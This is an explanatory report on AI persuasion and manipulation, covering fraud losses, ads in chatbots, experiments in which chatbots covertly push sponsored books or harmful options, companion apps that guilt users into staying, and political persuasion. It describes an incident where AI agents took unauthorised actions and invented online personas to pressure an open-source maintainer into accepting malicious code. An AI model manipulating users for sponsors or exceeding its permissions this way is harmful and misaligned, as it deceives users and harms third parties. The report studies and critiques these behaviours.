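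But the use of AI in a scam doesn't show that AI caused the loss. The same worker might have stolen the same money with a phrasebook and a script. Some of the $893 million may not involve using AI to deceive anyone, since a complaint about a fake "AI trading" product could also count as AI-related.

Losses reported to the FBI grew faster before chatbots were widely available. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. They then rose by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Growth might have slowed more without chatbots, so the trend doesn't show whether AI has added to the losses.

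Some estimates are much higher because they include unreported crimes. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group also put losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which may or may not be part of that total. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The group seems to have scaled up AI fraud by the same factor as everything else, which accounts for victims who don't report a fraud but not for those who report one without knowing that AI was involved.

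The $893 million is therefore best read as a rough total of losses in which victims noticed or suspected AI. It doesn't measure how much extra money AI has helped criminals steal, and no official figure does.

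## How do legitimate businesses use the same ability?

Honest businesses want people's trust as much as fraudsters do, and customers often gain by giving it. Someone looking for a novel may know only that they want something like the last one they enjoyed, but less bleak. A search box can do little with that, but a chatbot can ask what made the book bleak and then pick a few titles out of thousands. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro add in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) that an assistant could put customers' needs ahead of the shop's profit margins and warn customers about misleading claims.

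Many people already shop with AI. Salvi and colleagues cite industry estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% bought something with its help in December 2025.

If users pay for an AI assistant, its maker has a fairly simple reason to serve them well. If advertisers or sellers pay, the maker also has to please companies whose interests may differ from the users'.

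### Which assistants carry advertising?

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first to adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, the $8-a-month subscription. More expensive plans have no ads. By the end of August, ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

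Google brought ads to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and has since tested them in AI Mode, its conversational search. It also seems to be planning ads for its Gemini chatbot. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google DeepMind is hiring an engineering director to develop ads for the app. The listing describes using several of a person's messages to work out what they might buy.

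*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared the main assistants in May. Perplexity let people buy products in the chat. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of ads, including sponsored links and product placements that the user hadn't asked for. Shops also have their own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, but their customers know that a shop wants to sell them something.

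OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) to label ads clearly, keep them separate from answers and put users' trust ahead of revenue. It also says it does not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend there. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads, while advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. The system that picks the ads runs separately from the one that writes the answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

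If OpenAI keeps these promises, an ad for a meal kit can appear under a recipe without changing the recipe. But users have to trust the company to do so. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data or methods to see whether it has made answers favor a product. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, which shows that people still trusted ChatGPT but not that ads had left its answers unchanged.

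OpenAI's promises also leave room for change. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) compares the harmless-looking launch to Google's first ads 25 years earlier, and notes that OpenAI reserves the right to add new formats and ways for businesses to interact with users. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI accepted some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. At launch, OpenAI had said that ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as health. It could still keep that promise by showing health ads beside conversations about other topics.

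OpenAI also said in January that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying. The seller would then be part of the conversation, and models seem to promote sponsored products readily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, after mild prompting from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

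### The sponsored-book experiment

Salvi and colleagues tested how shoppers respond when a chatbot promotes a product instead of just listing it first. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced from about $3 to $10. They randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

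Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It searched the catalogue for what they wanted and showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. For one group, the chatbot described every book neutrally, and for the rest it was told to persuade them to choose the sponsored one. One of these latter groups also got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, while in another the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing.

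Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
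| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The rate with search was not statistically distinguishable from that, and the rate with the neutral chatbot was only slightly higher. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the rate by another 34 percentage points, so about a third of the people in that group chose a sponsored book because of the sales pitch. The five models were about equally persuasive.

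ChatGPT shows ads below its answers, and the ads are not supposed to influence those answers. This setup is closer to the neutral chatbot than to the persuasive one. The promise to keep answers independent therefore matters far more than where the ads appear on the screen.

The persuasive chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but the best predictor of a sale was how they described the others. They added warnings and reservations to unsponsored books, or made them sound dull. In the group with neither labels nor concealment, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Outright false claims were rare. The researchers did not control which tactics the chatbots used, so they can't be sure that criticizing or underselling the unsponsored books caused the extra sales. Customers could easily miss this tactic, though, because a dull description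 gives them no reason to be suspicious.

Labels may have done so little partly because a label on the sponsored book does not correct the description of the book next to it. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance, but labels may still have a modest benefit. The researchers designed the study to detect gaps of about ten points, so it could have missed a smaller one, and the group with labels took part a few weeks after the group without them.

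The group with labels may have scored low on detection because the survey asked about bias, and people didn't think an openly labelled promotion counted. In the other two persuasion groups, detection failed mainly because people noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of those who used the ordinary persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

Hiding the sales pitch made it weaker, mostly because the chatbot toned down its personal appeals and described the other books more fairly. The chatbot still sold sponsored books at nearly twice the rate of the search engine.

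### A book or a dollar

Before learning what the study was about, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a negligible 1.2 points with search. If 35% of a group kept the book at first, a 5-point fall means about six in seven of them still wanted it.

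Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. People who gave in only to please a chatbot would probably have taken the money more often than the others did. The experiment's design suggests a simpler reason as well. The chatbot first searched for books that fitted each person's request, and one of those was then picked at random for it to promote, so the pitch moved people between books that were all reasonable matches. Someone who asked for a crime novel and chose the sponsored one still got a crime novel, so they had little reason to regret the choice.

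This is fairly good evidence that the persuasion did not leave people with books they disliked. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have liked another book more, because they could swap their choice only for a dollar. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred $1, so most didn't care much which book they had. A test like this would be unlikely to detect a small loss.

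Real advertising might also do more harm than promoting products at random. The company willing to pay the most for promotion may have the highest margin, which could mean a higher price or a worse product, as with the sponsored flight. Participants in the book experiment weren't spending their own money, so price hardly mattered to them. Even if every customer had been happy, other writers would have lost readers because a chatbot made their books sound dull.

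The promised benefits to shoppers were modest too. People in all the chatbot groups enjoyed the experience more than those who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it soon.

### When users say goodbye

Many AI companion apps earn more when people stay longer, because their income comes from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps.

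In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, fear of missing out or some other manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. In some replies the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it pretended to hold the user back by force. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none of these tactics in 200 attempts.

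Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without objecting, but the test can't establish whether the other companies designed theirs to object. Character.ai, for instance, hosts millions of characters made by its users, and a model playing a jealous lover may object to a goodbye without any instruction from the company. The company still benefits if the objection keeps the user talking.

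The researchers then tested this in an experiment. After 15 minutes with an AI companion, 1,161 people said goodbye and each received one of six replies at random. Those who got a friendly farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent about 0.25 messages each. Those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages each, which is the basis for the paper's figure of "up to 14×" more engagement. When the companion begged people not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds.

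These people stayed only an extra minute or so, but they had already decided to go. Their answers linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed polite, and some even reassured the companion. In a further experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

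Companies can lose customers by using these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single exchange from a fictional app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 74 when the companion pretended to grab the user's arm and 70 when it was needy, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 when it promised one more thing. That promise was the tactic that kept people longest, and customers didn't seem to hold it against the company, although they might if they encountered it every night.

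### When people do better than AI

AI doesn't always get more money from customers than human staff do. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both AI and human callers to chase late payments. In a random sample of debts above 300 yuan (about $42), AI made the calls for half until the fifth day, while people made them for the other half. By then, AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than people had.

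People took over all the cases on the sixth day and soon closed most of the gap, which fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30 but barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments, so a few days of AI calls seem to have made them slightly less cooperative for a year.

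Part of the reason may be that people don't feel bound by a promise to a machine. On the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was an AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. AI callers cost less, but even with the savings on wages they were worth using only for small debts, where they did about as well as people.

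The lender's system improved most in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its callers were much cruder than today's AI. AI beat professional fundraisers in the more recent Save the Children experiment, but those participants were typing and giving away a small bonus, whereas debtors had to pay their own money after a phone call. A modern voice model might be much better at collecting debts, though debtors might still not feel bound by a promise to a more natural voice.

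Choi and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Luo and others in which AI callers that didn't disclose they were AI sold loan renewals as well as skilled human callers did. When the AI callers disclosed it at the start of the call, their success rate fell by 80%. Few people had much experience with capable chatbots at the time, so customers might react differently now.

### Earning trust and spending it

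A business that people trust can charge them for good advice or charge others for access to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loyal customer will bring the maker of an AI assistant $200 over the coming years, and that steering one purchase towards a sponsor earns the company an extra $2. Steering is then profitable if it drives away fewer than one in 100 of the customers it is used on.

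The book experiment suggests that a company could quietly steer customers with a chatbot and arouse little more suspicion than ordinary search does, so few customers would have a reason to leave. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% of people reported some bias, compared with about 12% of those using ordinary search (inferred from the paper's figures).

The company would still be taking a risk, because a former employee or a journalist could expose the practice, and it might then lose a large share of its customers at once. Rivals can also compete on trust, as Anthropic does by promising to keep ads out of Claude. These pressures most strongly restrain a company that expects to be in business for a long time and has a reputation to lose. They are weaker when a company needs money soon, or when customers cannot tell which assistant has served them badly.

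They are weaker still when the user did not choose the assistant. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, imagines a nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her burnout, her divorce and her unpaid bills. The hospital, which is short of staff, offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot has enough information to choose arguments that would work on her, and the hospital is its operator. She could stop confiding in it, but the hospital would still be her employer, and the chatbot would still have the information about her bills.

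## When does persuasion become manipulation, and can the difference be measured?

Suppose the hospital's chatbot mentions the nurse's unpaid bills just before it recommends the extra shifts. The bills are real and relevant, but also a sore point. Before calling this manipulation, most people would want to know who decided the chatbot should bring them up, whether the shifts would help her, and how she would feel if she saw the chatbot's instructions.

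Philosophers have proposed many tests for manipulation but have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three groups. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, often by staying hidden. The second defines it as tricking someone into a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a bad reason, and the third as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each definition misses obvious cases. For example, guilt trips and nagging are rarely hidden, and peer pressure need not involve a trick.

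### Six tests and three chatbots

Three invented chatbots show how the tests work. A fraudster's chatbot spends weeks befriending a lonely widower and then suggests a fake investment. A shop's chatbot recommends a coffee machine that it labels as sponsored. It says only true things about the machine but makes the others sound dull. A health service's chatbot urges parents to vaccinate their children against measles, describes what the disease can do to a child, and sends reminders to those who delay.

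| Test | Fraudster's chatbot | Shopping assistant | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are its claims true? | No | Yes, but one-sided | Yes |
| Is it open about being an AI and about who pays for it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it avoid using weakness or distress? | No, it uses his loneliness | Yes | Doubtful, since it frightens parents |
| Is it free of conflicts of interest? | No | No | Mostly |
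| Can the person easily leave? | Yes, until he has paid in | Yes | Yes, but the reminders continue |
| Would the person still endorse the choice once told everything? | No | Often | Usually |

The fraudster's chatbot fails nearly every test, although for the first few weeks the widower can stop replying whenever he likes. The other two are harder to judge.

The test of truth misses paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as the shopping assistant does with its customers. But even a speaker who doesn't want to mislead has to frame the facts in some way. The encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one described as having a "10% fatality rate". Some philosophers think deliberate framing is acceptable because a doctor has to say one or the other. The encyclopedia counters that passengers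 in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival out the door.

Whether the health chatbot exploits distress depends on how dangerous measles is. Under the trickery theory, an emotion is faulty when it doesn't suit the situation, so the chatbot may frighten parents only as much as the disease warrants. Someone who knew nothing about measles could not tell from the messages whether the chatbot had frightened parents too much.

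A conflict of interest is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't make advice manipulative. The sponsored coffee machine may be the best one in the shop. And a health service with nothing to sell might still exaggerate because it is sure it is right.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, uses the endorsement test to define a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Tarsney also wants to hold AI to stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people. Because the definition doesn't mention intent, it is easier to apply to a machine, but it also seems to count honest mistakes as manipulation.

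A choice based on a lie can also pass the endorsement test. Suppose the health chatbot made measles sound ten times as dangerous as it is, and a mother who learned this later was still glad she had vaccinated her son. Her choice would pass, but El-Sayed and colleagues would still count the deception as process harm, whatever its outcome. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which a friend manipulates a woman to stop her going back to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. It seems plausible that the friend did the right thing on balance and that an honest way of helping her would still have been better.

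The test also cannot show whether someone who is content with a choice, like most people in the sponsored-book experiment, would have been happier with another.

Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition. The encyclopedia quotes Anne Barnhill's suggestion that, for many practical purposes, finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem matters more than agreeing on what manipulation is. This seems the best approach to chatbots. A shop can stop its chatbot from playing down rival products without first deciding whether this counts as manipulation.

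### What a transcript leaves out

As with the two budgeting chatbots, "Have you eaten today?" reads the same whether it comes from a fraudster or from a health service checking on an elderly patient. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) argues that deception is becoming harder to spot as it moves from visible tricks in website design into default settings, automated suggestions and ordinary conversation.

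Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four things an investigator might look for, and a transcript settles none of them:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people improves the system's score in training. A system may have such an incentive and never act on it.
- **Intent:** whether the system in some sense plans its influence. Researchers don't agree on how to establish this.
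- **Covertness:** whether people know how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, because the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something.
- **Harm:** whether people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise. Comparing them with how they were before doesn't work, since people change anyway, often for the better.

An investigator who also had the system prompt, the sponsorship contract and the list of products the assistant passed over could answer most questions about the coffee machine. But Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let outsiders study their systems in use, because the findings might embarrass them. Researchers therefore tend to study chatbots they have built themselves, so they already know the hidden aim.

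### Counting tactics and measuring effects

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is the largest attempt so far to measure manipulation in this way. It consisted of nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Participants who talked to an AI used Gemini 3 Pro.

In the policy experiments, the model argued for or against a national policy, and participants could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their strategy. In health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective but more likely to cause side effects, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The organisations, funds and supplements were all invented, but participants didn't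 learn this until the end, so they believed their own money was at stake.

The researchers defined two measures, propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, calculated as the share of replies containing at least one of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, turning people against another group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, and casting doubt on their perception. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, compared with people who only read slanted information cards.

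The table shows two of the four outcomes, calculated from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the position the AI or the cards promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
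| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: staked their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy experiments, the share of replies with manipulative cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but the instruction made no statistically clear difference to any of the four outcomes. The study could have missed a real difference of a few points.

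People were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when people were already resisting.

The researchers sensibly conclude that propensity and efficacy need separate tests, but they counted cues in real conversations only for policy. In health, the instruction to manipulate clearly did make the model better at changing people's minds. In finance, it helped the model strengthen preferences people already had. Manipulative tactics may therefore add little unless ordinary arguments are scarce.

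The AI had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where the model without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. The health cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

Results in India differed from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to act on policy and health, for example, even though their existing views strengthened less. But these comparisons pooled the conditions, so they may reflect national differences in how readily people sign things or give up a bonus, rather than in how well AI persuades them.

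Neither measure isolates manipulation. Efficacy counts every change of mind, so a person who came to understand the risks of a fund counts the same as one whom the model misled. To measure propensity, the researchers used another AI to find manipulative cues. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human reviewers on only 57% of a set chosen to include many borderline cases. People struggled with these too, and on a small sample, experts and lay reviewers agreed no more often than they would by chance. Better software won't fully solve this, because people disagree about which cues are manipulative.

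### Advice with a right answer

Policy questions have no agreed right answer, so a change of mind can't show whether the AI helped or harmed anyone. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by giving 233 people imaginary problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones.

Each participant discussed three problems with an adviser running on GPT-4o. Some made purchases, such as a fitness tracker, where the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but expensive subscription fees. Others dealt with emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend, where the harmful options were avoiding the problem, venting and self-blame.

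One version of the adviser was neutral. The researchers gave the other two a hidden aim, expressed as a score of 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. One of these two also received a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Adviser | Purchases | Emotional problems |
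|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Even with the neutral adviser, people ended up preferring the good purchase only about 48% of the time, so the task was hard or the advice was mediocre. When the adviser had hidden aims, the share fell to about 15%.

Sabour and colleagues found that adding a list of tactics to an adviser's instructions made little difference. They conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics. Their evidence doesn't quite show this, because even the adviser without the list was told to reason about the person's beliefs and emotions and to consider weaknesses linked to their personality. An adviser given only a sales target might have less influence. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary person, with nothing of their own at stake.

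Most people liked the advisers that misled them. Among people with emotional problems, 76% to 86% found these advisers helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral adviser. Among shoppers whose adviser had the list of tactics, 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, but only about 10% of people with emotional problems did.

The adviser with the list mostly used pleasant methods. More than four-fifths of its replies relied on charm, diversion, justification or stirring up good feelings, while guilt, urgency and invented facts were each rare. None of the four common methods is among Google DeepMind's eight cues, so a system that searched only for those cues could miss most of what this adviser did.

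*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) asked participants to choose between two providers of the same imaginary index fund, which differed only in their fees. The better choice can be calculated, though few people would see it at a glance. In an example with invented numbers, one provider takes $1 from each deposit and 10% of the final pot, while the other takes $5 and 4%. From a deposit of $100, the first leaves $99 × 0.90 = $89.10 and the second $95 × 0.96 = $91.20, before any gains or losses. The market multiplies both amounts equally, so the second provider is better however the fund performs. With a deposit of $50, the first is better, at $44.10 against $43.20.

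A random draw decided which provider the chatbot promoted. Compared with people who had no advice, the share choosing correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers who earned a commission but had no professional background also influenced people in both directions, but less strongly.

The chatbot influenced participants just as much when they knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. It could therefore pass a test of whether it discloses its sponsor and still leave people worse off.

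### Manipulation that nobody intended

In all these experiments, a person gave the AI its aim. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that the trickery theory works well in such cases because it focuses on the manipulator's intent, but works poorly when an AI manipulates people without anyone intending it to.

Carroll and colleagues describe two ways an AI system could learn to manipulate people. A model trained on human writing can pick up manipulative habits from it. A system rewarded for approval, clicks or viewing time may also learn to do whatever increases them. For example, it might draw people into a long video series that they keep watching only because they have already spent hours on it.

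The Google DeepMind study offers some evidence that a goal of persuading someone can be enough to lead a model to manipulate. In conversations with simulated participants, manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of replies when the model's task was to help the person decide, and in 22.3% when it had a side to argue for but no instruction to manipulate.

The clearest real case of manipulation occurred in July 2026, when an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents were asked to solve a cybersecurity challenge and that nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, the agent invented several people online to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

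The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and a setup mistake made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that the people were real. Still, no human had planned the deception the maintainer faced.

This would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires a human-like intention to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a system can instead be manipulative because its designers did not take enough care to prevent it. By that standard, a shop that rewarded its assistant for sales and never checked how it made them would be responsible for the manipulation, even if nobody there had wanted it.

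## Do these effects add up to a risk for society?

A chatbot that shifts one voter's opinion by a few points on a scale does little harm, if any. But the same chatbot could talk to millions of people. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how many of them would listen and whether the effects would add up or cancel out.

### Getting people to listen

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI persuades people in experiments but doubts that it will make as much difference as some people claim. He thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. In the experiments, researchers paid participants to talk to a chatbot, but few people would spend ten minutes arguing about policy with a political bot without being paid.

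Some of the scientists behind the most alarming results share this doubt. In the large British study of political persuasion, AI was most persuasive when people spent a long time on arguments full of information. Ben Tappin and the other researchers on the study think those conditions may be the hardest to achieve in the real world, according to LSE, the London university where he works. In Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, the political scientist Ethan Porter also expects it to be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all.

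Some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters ahead of the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate, text thousands of people at once and record what each of them wants. Some people in the industry told NPR that political texts are annoying and that AI won't improve them.

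One campaign's results support the pessimists. Tadepalli reports that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that rate, a million texts would get replies from 17,000 people. If one in 20 of those people changed their vote (an invented and probably generous figure), the campaign would gain 850 votes.

Tadepalli also looks for AI's influence in the overall election result. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many other reasons and advertisements don't test whether conversations with AI persuade people. Foreign influence operations are a better test, since the people who run them have few scruples about lying.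 In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Rival persuaders may also cancel each other out. If both parties have equally good chatbots, each may win back the voters it loses to the other. But even if the result of the vote stays the same, voters who hear different falsehoods from each side end up worse informed. Some persuaders also aren't trying to shift opinion towards one side. *Can AI persuade us?*, by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, describes an operation linked to China that used AI to write polarising posts on both sides of the political spectrum. And in a romance-baiting scam, there is no rival persuader in the chat to argue that the victim should keep the money.

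### What a persuaded voter costs

Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated what these effects mean for a campaign's budget. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their two survey experiments. In the first, 5,150 people watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told some participants it was an AI and posed as a person with others. The video and both versions of the chatbot were about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. The second experiment, on three other policies, found either no consistent difference or a slight advantage for the human.

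The researchers then simulated the cost of using these methods on real voters, including the cost of reaching them. They estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a chatbot and about $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign that spent $1 million would persuade 13,000 to 21,000 people with a chatbot and about 10,000 with traditional methods.

However, Chen and colleagues found that traditional methods still scale better than chatbots. A campaign can put a video in front of millions of people who never asked to see it, while a chatbot needs each of them to reply. Once the chatbot has talked to the few who are willing, the campaign can't reach many more by spending more money.

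Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones have since beaten expert persuaders by a wide margin. A more persuasive model lowers the cost per vote even if reaching people costs as much as before. Suppose it costs $5 to get a voter into a conversation. If one in ten voters changes their mind, each vote gained costs $50, and if one in five does, it costs $25. The number of people willing to talk is the same in both cases, so AI could make votes much cheaper for campaigns to win without being able to win over most of the electorate.

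### Arguing on Reddit

People sometimes volunteer for an argument on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where they post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. According to Linch, the accounts used GPT-4o and changed minds better than about 98% of the forum's real users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o had written for similar posts, the model ranked at only about the 78th percentile.

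The AI accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Someone who had suffered abuse could have taken the false counsellor's words as professional advice. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

The result is also hard to interpret. A supposed victim's story is evidence that an honest user without that experience can't offer, so the invented experiences may explain much of the AI's persuasiveness. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to AI accounts and human users, so the AI may have replied to people who were easier to persuade. The forum's members had also asked for counterarguments, so the obstacle that Simon and Tappin describe didn't apply.

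Linch thinks the dishonesty makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That seems right for fraud and propaganda. The experiment is fair evidence that a lying AI can win public arguments against ordinary people when readers came for an argument, but it doesn't show that AI can influence people who came for something else.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

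A company that runs a popular assistant could slip its views into conversations people are already having with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this works. They built a chatbot with the usual features, including web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to an ordinary version or a biased one for another eight weeks.

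The biased version argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally, as in a conversation about jobs. The researchers chose this policy because it touches on many everyday topics and few Americans have firm views about it. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

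| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support, as if in a referendum | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect on the scale was barely statistically significant, and the one-point change in support was consistent with zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect.

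One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the biased assistant had come across any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% still never came across a mention. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

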